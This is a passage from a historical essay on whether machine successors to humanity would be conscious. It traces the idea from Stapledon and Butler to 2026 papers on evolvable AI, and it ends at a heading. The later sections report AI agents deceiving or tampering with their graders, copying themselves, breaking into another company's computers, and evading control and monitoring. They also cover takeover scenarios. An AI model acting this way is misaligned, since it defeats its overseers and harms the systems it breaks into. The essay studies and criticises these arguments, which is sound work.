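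Olaf Stapledon was less sure that purely intellectual beings would enjoy their victory. His *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. One species, the Third Men, creates the Great Brains, each a mass of brain tissue in a concrete tower, with machinery in place of a body. The Brains soon take control of their makers and wipe out those who resist. They pursue knowledge for ages, then stop making progress. They are curious but lack the bodily instincts that make other things matter to people, and they realise that they cannot grasp something about the value of things. They therefore design the Fifth Men, who have both bodies and excellent brains. The Fifth Men eventually destroy the Brains.

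The Great Brains are conscious and can feel disappointment. They resemble Wells's Martians, and in this case the influence is documented. Stapledon told Wells in 1931 that he had not acknowledged Wells's influence for the same reason that a man does not acknowledge the air he breathes.

### The example of the ants

By the 1920s both biologists and novelists were comparing civilised people with social insects. The newspaper review *Men and Insects* summarises the views of the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler. He found that each time an insect colony became more integrated, its members lost some of their individual power, became more specialised and mattered only as parts of the whole. He saw "a similar regressive development of the individual" in civilised people, beginning with their sense organs. He offered his thoughts on the future of the human race only as a guess.

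Wells had once imagined insects on the moon whose bodies fitted their jobs, but he did not think society had changed real people in this way. *The science of life*, a popular account of biology that he wrote with his son G. P. Wells and Thomas Huxley's grandson Julian, argues that social life has taken nothing away from man and has only added restraints. It describes man as still a fierce animal, though one caught young and trained.

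Wells and his colleagues had the stronger argument. Most worker ants leave no offspring and help a queen, usually their mother, to breed. Selection can strip workers of any trait the colony doesn't need, because the colony's success spreads the family's genes. A clerk, by contrast, may have children of his own, and they do not inherit his adjustment to the office. Even for ants, the comparison shows only that a worker's abilities shrink, and nobody had measured what it felt like to be a worker.

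### Seidenberg's theory of history

Roderick Seidenberg's *Posthistoric Man* (1950) presented the insect colony as the end point of all human history. Seidenberg, a German-born American architect, had unwelcome experience of organisation himself. Elwell's *Roderick Seidenberg & Post-Historic Society* describes how the army drafted him in 1917 and he declared himself an absolute conscientious objector. A court martial sentenced him to twenty years for refusing to clean a parade ground. He served about a year and a half, some of it alone in a dark cell on bread and water, with his wrists in manacles for nine hours a day. He later designed the exterior of the New Yorker Hotel.

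As Elwell sets it out, Seidenberg's argument runs like this:

1. The earliest people lived by instinct and custom, within narrow limits, and hardly changed over an immense period.
2. Intelligence developed to deal with situations in which instinct gave no guidance. Consciousness belongs to the tension between the two, and history is the period in which they compete.
3. Individuals have not become cleverer, but knowledge accumulates in tools and institutions. Farming and then the Scientific Revolution tipped the balance towards this collective intelligence.
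4. Intelligence works through organisation, and organisation spreads, because it needs everything it deals with to be predictable.
5. Growth has limits. Once society has adjusted itself to its surroundings, change will slow down and stop.
6. With the tension gone, the individual's consciousness will wither. The "icy fixity" that follows may last as long as prehistory did.

The fourth step is the strongest. A factory that runs to a timetable needs its coal on time, so the mine and the railway between them must keep timetables too. Seidenberg compared the machine to a crystal that makes whatever it touches crystallise. In his sequel, *Anatomy of the Future* (1961), he pointed out that opponents are drawn in as well, since workers can bargain with a corporation only by organising themselves. He thought that only anarchists rejected organisation on principle, and that they had no influence. Elwell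 disagrees, saying that their numbers and influence have grown.

Seidenberg's original idea in *Posthistoric Man* was that people would be outgrown by their own institutions. Butler's philosopher had feared engines, and Forster's characters lived inside a machine. In Seidenberg's account, institutions go on solving problems while the people who carry out the procedures understand less and, in the end, feel less, and this can happen without a machine that can think or breed.

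The last step is much weaker than the fourth. Seidenberg associated consciousness with purpose and the ability to choose a direction, and organisation may well take those away, but a postal clerk who follows the rule-book all day can still feel that his feet hurt. Seidenberg's own life is also evidence against him. As a manacled prisoner he had very little choice, yet his letters complained of the monotony and passionately declared his love for the artist Mabel Dwight.

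The third step also weakens the sixth. If people's mental capacities have stayed the same since prehistory, then five thousand years of growing organisation have not altered the brain, and it is unclear why more of it should. By 1950 few biologists in the West would have accepted an appeal to use-inheritance. He could answer that the mind is a social product from the start, as he believed, so a society might stop producing it. This is plausible for habits of self-examination, which people learn from one another, but not for sensations such as toothache, which nobody has to learn to feel.

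Seidenberg cited Goethe's remark that trees do not grow up to the sky, but a settled world society that had stopped growing would still meet new diseases and bad harvests. Somebody would have to decide what to do about them, and Bergson's and Butler's accounts both imply that this person would be fully conscious. Seidenberg also held that knowledge could grow without end but that intelligence, the ability to make sense of it, could not. Elwell replies that artificial general intelligence may soon exceed ours by many orders of magnitude. If so, rapid change would last longer than Seidenberg expected, though machines might do the thinking instead of people.

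Other writers saw the same trend and predicted the opposite. The Spectator's *Animum, Non Coelum* (1929) reviewed a book by Gerald Heard in which humanity passes from group consciousness through individuality to "Super-Consciousness". Teilhard de Chardin (1951), in *The Phyletic Structure of the Human Group*, argued that as people crowded together on a finite globe, the pressure would force them to new heights of consciousness. Seidenberg and Teilhard agreed that mankind was becoming a single system, but neither had a way to tell whether a more closely connected person feels more or less.

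The most useful criticism of Seidenberg came from his friend Lewis Mumford, the American critic of cities and technology. Mumford credited him with the phrase "post-historic man" and summarised his ideas respectfully in *The Transformations of Man* (1956). *The New Adam*, the Spectator's review of that book, describes the future Mumford had in mind. Education would give people built-in responses, the mechanical process would absorb every purpose that departed from it, and life would become "a mechanically engineered coma".

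Mumford did not believe this had to happen. He argued that much standardisation is compatible with freedom, because it can free a society for its higher functions, as reflexes do for a body. Travellers, for instance, do not have to think about a standard railway gauge. James had defended habit in the same way. Mumford's argument refutes Seidenberg's claim that organisation must end in unconsciousness, but it does not settle what people will do with the attention they save. Mumford hoped for a world culture that would unite people without making them alike, and modestly called this hope a myth. A critic in The Spectator (1973) complained that Mumford's own accounts of technology had the air of inevitability he attacked in others.

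Elwell compares Seidenberg's theory with the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy and mentions no debt to Butler, Eliot or Wells. The closest parallel is the insect-like "millennium" that Butler predicted in *Life and Habit*, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Seidenberg had read Butler. One copy of *Posthistoric Man* belonged to the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson, and later passed to the Eugenics Society.

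## Computer scientists and novelists take up the idea, 1951 to 2014

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, named Samuel Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), whereas many early twentieth-century writers with similar ideas left no proof that they had read him. Turing was speaking on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He said that once machines had started to think, they would soon outstrip us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, citing Butler's *Erewhon*.

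Turing had in mind a machine that would keep a record of its experiences. A teacher would train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The pleasure key only had to make the machine repeat whatever it had just done, and its name does not mean that the machine would enjoy anything. Situations that had often been followed by a press of the pleasure key would come to count as desirable in themselves. Alfred Marshall had designed something similar in the 1860s, but his paper was still unpublished, so Turing cannot have borrowed from it.

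He also predicted that intellectuals would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. George Eliot's Trost had offered the same reassurance in 1879. A few sentences later, though, Turing predicted that the machines would take control.

Turing didn't ask in the talk whether these machines would feel anything, but he had dealt with that question in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which lists *Erewhon* among its references. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same goes for other people, he wrote, but we politely assume that everyone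 thinks. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but saw no need to solve the mystery before finding out what machines could do.

### Wiener and the machine's purposes

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took Butler's warning more seriously than most readers did. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, complained that people dismissed Butler because they believed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it. He thought the machines of Butler's day were less dangerous because they supplied only power. This slightly understates what machines did in the 1870s, when the Bank of England already used one to check sovereigns.

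Wiener's counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts), which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. It scores each possible move by adding up features such as captured pieces and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. In an invented example, a captured piece counts 3 and each available next move counts 1. A move that captures a piece and leaves four next moves scores 7, and one that captures nothing but leaves eight scores 8, so the program chooses the second. It then reviews its past games and adjusts the weights. If those games show that captures matter more than their weight reflects, it might raise that weight to 5. The first move would then score 9, and the program would choose it instead. After some hours of this process, the program could beat Samuel.

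Butler's philosopher in *Erewhon* never explained how machines would come to have ends of their own. Wiener showed that machines can do damage without them, by pursuing ends that people have given them. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games might win on points even though the country was destroyed. Machines also work faster than we do, so we may understand what one is doing only after it has finished. Wiener advised us to be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want.

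Wiener also compared machines with slaves. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have managed their duller Roman owners, and that as machines improve, Butler's catastrophe "comes nearer and nearer". The bottle factory is the better argument, because a Greek slave wanted things for himself before anyone bought him, while the checkers program only plays checkers. None of these dangers depends on whether the machine is conscious.

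In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener added that machines could make other machines in their own image. He described natural selection as a kind of learning by the race, as Herbert Spencer and Butler might have done, though his version needed no inherited memories. John von Neumann had worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s. His machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the offspring and then as a text to copy into it. A change in the description therefore passes to later generations. Disraeli's machines made other machines but had no such way to pass on changes, and Butler's depended on engineers for it.

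### A crusade and a welcome

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a war against thinking machines called the Butlerian Jihad. Sci Phi Journal quotes the book's glossary, which dates the crusade from 201 to 108 B.G. (before the founding of a guild of space pilots) and gives the commandment it left behind, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The journal states that the name alludes to Samuel Butler, while Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* says only that people think Butler's 1863 letter inspired it. The allusion is very likely, since the Erewhonians also destroyed their machines and fought long wars over it, but later novels by Herbert's son named the crusade after a character called Serena Butler instead.

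Herbert's characters fear the people who control machines more than they fear a new species. One of them explains that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let "other men with machines" enslave them. The glossary lists conscious robots among the enemy, so they were not fighting unfeeling successors either. After the war, people train to do the computers' work.

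In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the replacement of humans by machines, which the Erewhonians had gone to war to prevent. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He regarded them as our offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes, and he was content for humanity to fade away like an aged parent. Butler's philosopher had recoiled from the thought of being superseded, but Moravec compared it to being outdone by one's children, which parents usually hope for.

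The comparison is comforting only if the children have lives of their own to enjoy. Moravec thought they would, because he believed a person is a pattern of activity that can continue in any material that supports it. He described an operation to move a human mind into a computer. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that imitates it, and gives the patient a button that switches between the program and the living tissue. When the patient can no longer tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next.

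The button does not fix the weakness in J. D. Bernal's plan to replace the brain gradually. If the program sends the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no change, whether or not the patient has lost any feeling.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, took the title of his *Darwin among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. One of his subjects was Nils Barricelli, who in 1953 used a computer at Princeton to run populations of numbers that copied themselves, collided and mutated. Some formed groups that copied only as a whole, and others acted as parasites on these groups. Unlike Butler's machines, Barricelli's numbers reproduced without human help once he had set the rules, but they were very far from intelligent.

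Dyson suggested that intelligence might emerge across a network of computers. This is close to Butler's description of a steam-engine as "a city or society". Dyson wrote that he was on nature's side, but that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

### Bostrom's outsourcers

By then computer scientists had supplied believable versions of three of the four Victorian premises: mechanism, selection and reproduction. The fourth, that consciousness has no effects, had dropped out of the discussion, along with the idea of an unconscious successor to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom revived that idea in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), with an argument that did not need the fourth premise. He appears to have done so independently of Eliot.

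Bostrom was attacking what he called the Panglossian view, after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution turned microbes into people, so we can trust it to go on producing better things. Eliot's Trost, who expected ours to become the best of all possible worlds, would have agreed. Bostrom replied with a scenario in which evolution goes on producing more intelligent things until there is nobody left to care about:

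1. Engineers learn to upload minds, which means scanning a brain in detail and running it as software. Uploads can copy themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate an upload's faculties into modules and to connect modules from different minds.
3. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads.
4. An upload that needs its accounts done finds it cheaper to rent a specialised arithmetic module than to keep up its own arithmetic. It then rents a module to put its thoughts into words, and another to run its affairs in line with its goals.
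5. Uploads that insist on doing these things for themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and competition gradually removes them.
6. A society of modules remains, cleverer and more intricate than anything now alive, and possibly without a single being whose welfare matters.

The first two steps restate the premise of mechanism. La Mettrie would have accepted them and added that an upload has feelings. The fifth step applies Butler's argument about the mill-owners and their looms to modules.

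Uploads would also reproduce more easily than anything the Victorians imagined, because a file can be copied without an engineer or a pregnancy. If an upload needed a week to earn the price of a copy of itself, a variant with a 1% advantage in offspring would take over in less than 18 years, compared with 23,000 years in humans.

Unlike the Victorians, Bostrom does not assume that consciousness does nothing. His scenario works even if William James was right that consciousness steers the brain. Consciousness may do valuable work in an uploaded mind, as long as an unconscious module can do the same work for less. Most of the evidence that feeling has a function therefore does not count against his argument.

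The last step of Bostrom's argument has its own weak point. Nobody knows how to find out whether an arithmetic module taken from a conscious brain would feel anything. A system of connected modules might also be conscious as a whole, since a brain too consists of specialised parts that exchange signals. Bostrom allowed that the most efficient arrangement might resemble a human mind, but saw no strong reason to count on it. He presented a future without consciousness as a possibility, and thought it bad enough to guard against.

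At the fourth step, an upload that has outsourced its arithmetic, speech and decisions consists of little more than a list of goals and a bank balance. It never chose to die, and each purchase was sensible. James had expected people to use the attention freed by habit for higher work, but in Bostrom's market an upload can buy that work too. Roderick Seidenberg had imagined individuals dwindling in a similar way as organisations took over their thinking, though his individuals still had bodies and would have continued to feel pain.

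In a second scenario, the survivors may well remain conscious but have no fun. Bostrom suggested that people joke, dance and make art partly to show others how healthy and clever they are. If an easy test could certify the same qualities, beings that spent no time on display would leave more copies, and drudges might come to dominate. They would keep their intellect and lose their pleasures, the opposite of what Ray Lankester had feared for Europeans.

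Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single world authority strong enough to change which kinds of being prosper. It might tax beings that had given up everything worthwhile for efficiency. The Erewhonians had tried to solve their problem in one country. If the mill-owner argument is right, a country that smashes its looms falls behind its neighbours, so any restraint has to be global. But if a singleton governed badly, it would have no competitors to remove it.

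### Watts's vampires

Two years later the Canadian novelist Peter Watts imagined an unconscious successor to the human mind in *Blindsight*. A spaceship's crew investigates an alien vessel that answers their questions in fluent English. Their linguist decides that it understands nothing and compares it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols to produce sensible replies. The vessel has passed the test of conversation that Descartes thought no machine could pass. The creatures on board outwit the crew even though they are not conscious.

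The novel also has vampires, an extinct branch of humanity that geneticists have revived because they are brilliant at finding patterns. Their ancestors died out after humans began to put up buildings, because the sight of right angles gave them seizures. The narrator, Siri Keeton, comes to believe that the vampires were "weeding out" their consciousness before they went extinct. As he drifts home, the broadcasts from Earth change to traffic control, telemetry and, now and then, a frightened voice from a ship that others are chasing. He can't remember when he last heard music. He suspects that the vampires have taken over and that he may soon be the only being left who feels anything.

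Watts used two of the old fears in one book. The aliens threaten to displace us, and the vampires are our close relatives, in whom consciousness was fading.

Watts, who has a doctorate in marine biology, set out the scientific case in an appendix, *Notes and References*. He argued that the unconscious mind does nearly all mental work, and that self-awareness is slow, uses a lot of resources and distracts. A creature absorbed in its own sensations may miss a predator, and he asked what use there was in "obsessing on a sunset". He cited fruit flies that learned well but lost to duller flies when they competed for food, and laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains until they starved.

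These examples are better evidence about other things than about consciousness. The flies show that learning has drawbacks, not that consciousness does, as Watts admitted after spending a whole book separating intelligence from consciousness. The rats show that a reward-seeking system can go wrong when it finds a short cut, but so can a program without feelings. Watts also noted that orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors more reliably than chimpanzees, and wondered whether cleverer apes were outgrowing self-awareness, though he immediately conceded that humans don't fit the pattern. Recognising oneself in a mirror is also different from feeling, since an animal that fails the mirror test can still be in pain.

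Watts is more convincing when he answers the objection that natural selection would have removed consciousness long ago if it were such a handicap. He replied that the dodo could have made the same argument for its own superiority shortly before sailors arrived. Selection takes time, and a species may survive only because nothing better has turned up yet. This weakens any argument that consciousness must be useful because we still have it, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness is harmful.

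Watts called the book a thought experiment and hoped that its premise was false. He was about as committed to it as Butler had been to his evolving engines, and more open about his doubts. The novelist Elizabeth Bear (2011), in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade*, could think of only one other novel that treated consciousness as self-destructive, Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos* (1985), in which the last human beings evolve over a million years into small-brained animals like seals and are much better off. The decay Vonnegut described is cheerful, and the animals still have feelings, since they laugh when one of them breaks wind.

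### Four cars and a word puzzle

As *Blindsight* went through copy-editing, Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues published experiments in *Science* that seemed to support its premise. People choosing between four cars apparently chose better after doing a word puzzle than after thinking about the cars. Watts added the study to his notes at the last minute. It was the closest thing he had to a direct comparison of conscious and unconscious thinking.

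Across six early experiments by researchers who believed in the effect, 62% of the 150 distracted people picked the best option, compared with 31% of the 172 who deliberated. Picking at random among four options would succeed 25% of the time, so people who thought carefully for three or four minutes apparently did little better than chance. But the groups were small. The first car experiment in *Science* compared two groups of 20 people.

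Doubts arose early. In 2008, Acker repeated the experiment with 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for distraction (*New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*). He then combined 17 experiments and again found little evidence of an advantage. The experiments with the largest effects had the fewest participants.

Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran a much larger test with 399 psychology students in Amsterdam, under the conditions that supporters of the effect had said suited it best. Each student saw 12 facts about each of four cars or four flats, on 48 screens shown for two and a half seconds each. The best option had nine good features, the worst three, and the other two six each. Every student made one choice after a three-minute word search and another after thinking the options over. Half had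 to think for the full three minutes, and the rest could stop when they liked.

The students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating. That is about 15 more correct choices out of 399, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the researchers counted only each student's first choice, the rates were almost equal, at 55.2% after the puzzle and 55.6% after deliberation. They calculated that someone who had thought it equally likely that the effect was absent or as large as its supporters' experiments implied should now favour its absence by nearly 8 to 1. The result is weaker evidence against an effect much smaller than the supporters had reported.

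Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled their result with 60 earlier ones. Of the 61, 45 showed no statistically significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. On average, distraction helped by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small effect. Results from small studies vary widely, but they should fall evenly on both sides of the average if journals publish all of them. Small studies favouring deliberation were missing. When the researchers added estimates of the ten missing results, the average fell to 0.018, which is practically nothing.

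Watts (2015), in *False Prophecy*, took the news with good humour. He objected that a significant result already allows for a small sample. This is true of a single experiment, but if twenty teams test an effect that doesn't exist, one will probably get a significant result by chance, and that team is the most likely to publish. He argued more convincingly that if distracted people do just as well as people who deliberate, consciousness still gives no advantage, although he admitted that "Nonconscious Isn't Any Worse" was a weaker slogan.

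The experiments don't support even the weaker slogan. The distracted students were conscious both when they read about the cars and when they chose. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people make up their minds as they learn the facts, and students who could stop deliberating when they liked did so after an average of 23 seconds. Watts replied that this made conscious analysis irrelevant in both groups. The suggestion would make the extra three minutes irrelevant, but nobody tested students who had learned about the cars without being conscious of them.

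In the comments under the post, a reader using the name Nestor raised an older difficulty. If consciousness controls nothing, he asked, how can it interfere? The harm might come from Thomas Huxley's "special apparatus" for producing consciousness rather than from consciousness itself, but a study of how people choose cars cannot show whether such an apparatus exists.

In the same post, Watts wrote that he was probably not the first to ask whether we would be better off without consciousness, but that he had reinvented the idea on his own. Eliot's Theophrastus had called consciousness an idle parasite 127 years before *Blindsight* was published.

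### A Disneyland without children

Both lines of thought appear in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book concerns a takeover by a single machine that pursues a badly chosen goal. In his best-known example, an AI that manages a paperclip factory turns the earth, and then as much of the universe as it can reach, into paperclips. In Wiener's example, the same mistake in choosing a goal only bankrupted the owner of a bottle factory.

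Bostrom returned to his outsourcers in a later chapter, which considers a world where many machines compete and none takes charge. He pictured a society of economic and technological marvels with no conscious being to benefit from them, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Eliot's planet of "mute orations" was much the same, but Bostrom's image is sadder because it implies that people built the place for someone to enjoy.

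Eliot's essay never explained why people would let the machines go so far, whereas Bostrom's uploads have a commercial reason for every step.

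## Would AI successors feel anything, and would it matter? The argument from 2015 to 2026

Elon Musk, who recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, argued about the future of AI with Larry Page, a founder of Google, at a birthday party in California. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the party to 2013, and the *New York Times* to 2015. Page thought that if machines one day surpassed people, that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light that we should not let go out. Page replied that machine consciousness would be worth just as much, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring his own kind.

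Page's reply works only if the machine is conscious, so it doesn't apply to the unfeeling successors that George Eliot imagined and Bostrom thought possible. The Victorian case for such successors had four premises. The one that has held up best is mechanism, the claim that a machine can do the work of a mind. Descartes thought no machine could respond sensibly to whatever people said to it, or cope with every kind of situation. Language models now converse on almost any subject, and the same model can write software, explain a contract and prove a theorem.

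### Do AI systems evolve?

The selection premise got its best-known modern statement from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, took three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argued that AI would meet all of them:

1. *Variation.* Companies, armies and private users adapt AI systems to different jobs, so there will be many kinds.
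2. *Retention.* Developers build new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones.
3. *Differential fitness.* People copy some systems more than others.

Hendrycks then argued that the winners would be selfish. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI can do everything the first can and a little more, so it will earn more and its design will spread. Companies that keep a person checking every decision will lose to companies that don't. This is Samuel Butler's argument about the mill-owners and their looms, applied to managers. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's design at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything, so an unconscious successor could be selfish. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal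 will eat it.

His first two conditions are hard to dispute. His claim that selection favours selfish AIs is weaker, because it depends on what buyers reward. A bank that pays large fines for its software's offences would choose an AI that never breaks the law.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made this objection in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), comparing AI with domestic animals. Wolves evolved by fighting for food and mates, but people bred dogs to be friendly, and companies likewise select AI systems that are obedient and helpful. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

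*Evolvable AI*, a paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, took up this distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. It calls AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can evolve by natural selection. In the paper's "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In its "ecosystem" scenario nobody does, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. Digital experiments such as Tierra, a program of the early 1990s, show what to expect in an ecosystem. In Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' instructions to copy themselves, though no one had designed them and they had no intelligence.

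Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that breeding will keep AI tame. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which is what an AI would need to escape control. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. They also point out that a successor need not be cleverer than we are, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without a brain. Wells used much the same principle when he had bacteria kill his Martians.

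Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He made four main objections:

- Even the most advanced self-improving systems are still bred. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, keeps the versions that do well on coding tests, and people chose the tests.
- Having many breeders is not the same as having none. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog.
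- Greater intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Chess computers have far outstripped grandmasters and are no harder to control.
- If some AI did escape, an arms race would probably follow, as with computer viruses, and tame AI systems would help hunt down the wild ones.

The chess example is the weakest of these. A chess program can only choose moves, so it has no way to resist control however well it plays. An AI agent that can write code, send messages and rent computers does have a way. The point about breeders is better, but it shows only that people are doing the selecting, not that they will get what they want.

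In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stressed that breeders can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour, and that no amount of testing rules out a rare disaster. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They granted that these abilities had not evolved, but thought the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complained that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution until someone explains how to measure when a system has passed from one to the other.

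### A market that bred bad arithmetic

An experiment from October 2026 shows that people can set the rules of selection and still get something they do not want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

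In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of one used by the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, they ran a third set of trials without money and removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

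| What cost money | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Nothing | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

No agent knew the rules, remembered earlier rounds or learned whether it had been right, so none could have planned to cheat. In the second market, accuracy collapsed even though nobody had put a price on it. Long multiplication takes many tokens to work out, and the prompts that discouraged the working also made the answers less accurate. Something similar may have happened to cavefish, if selection for another trait damaged their eyes.

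The experiment is very small, and the buyer invited the result by paying for any answer. The rise from 38% to 67% without any market could be chance, or rewording may tend to make prompts more thorough. But the drop to 10% went against that tendency. The result is also relevant to Bostrom's outsourcers, who lose their consciousness through a series of sensible cost savings. If some valuable property of an AI depended on lengthy thinking, a market that charged for thinking could remove that property without anyone noticing it had been there.

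### Will they treat us kindly?

Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would treat us well because they would depend on us. Two financial economists at MIT, Lo and Zhao (2026), tested this forecast mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and observed that dependence is not enough. If one family of AI systems makes people richer, and people then build more computers for every family, its selfish rivals share the benefit without bearing the burden of helping.

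They found a way for helpfulness to pay. Copies of one AI share the same code and computers, so one fault can stop them all, and people can choose which to restore. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal year, each selfish copy becomes two, while a helpful copy spends its spare resources on people and remains one. One year in ten there is a crash, after which people restore every helpful copy and no selfish ones. If a fraction *f* of a family is helpful, then over ten years the family grows by a factor of

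(2 − *f*)^9 × *f*.

An entirely selfish family doubles for nine years and is then wiped out, while an entirely helpful one survives but never grows. The family grows most, about fortyfold, when *f* is one fifth. Selection therefore favours some kindness as a form of insurance.

The insurance loses its value if selfish copies can also survive a crash, either because they can restore themselves or because people mistake them for helpful ones. With these numbers, once more than about 18% of them survive, the most successful family contains no helpful copies. Lo and Zhao's full model has similar limits. It is also limited by human behavior, because telling helpful systems from selfish ones takes effort that each person would rather leave to someone else. Even where some kindness survives, it may be too little to keep humanity going. In their most reassuring result, AI that cannot restore itself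 cannot drive the human population to zero, because it declines when we do.

Punishment is not a simple remedy either, since Lo and Zhao show that severe penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. They cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. This challenges Boudry's earlier explanation that apparent deception by AI is largely storytelling learned from human writing. The break-in was real, but the agents behind it were trained by people rather than shaped by natural selection in the wild.

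Use-inheritance, which biologists abandoned, works in AI. When training improves a model, every later copy has the improvement, as if the pianist in *Life and Habit* had children who could play his fugue at birth. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares three kinds of evolution: one that works by selection alone, one that also passes on what a system has learned, and one in which the AI designs and chooses the variants. When learning works well, each kind is faster than the one before.

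### Machines that make machines

The last kind of evolution has partly begun. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, used its internal work records to estimate how much of its AI research Claude was doing. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached AL5.

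Butler said that people were to machines what the bumblebee is to red clover. The comparison was inexact, because engineers in his day designed their engines, while bees don't design clover. Engineers at Anthropic are becoming a little more like bees, since they say roughly what they want and the machine works out how to make it, though they still decide which model to train and release. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Harris likewise assumes that AI programs will design their successors while people, at first, decide which lines of descent receive computing power.

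"Supervises" is a broad term here. About 30,000 AI agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 of the most serious to a human. Soni adds in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

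The 26% is a share of research and development, which does not include making chips, building power stations or mining copper. A model that could design its successor unaided would therefore still need a very large human industry to run it. Eliot's Theophrastus asked why machines that need less and less attention should not finally need none. Seven months of figures from one company are too little evidence to settle that question, but the human attention that models need for research is falling quickly.

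### Why a capable AI might feel nothing

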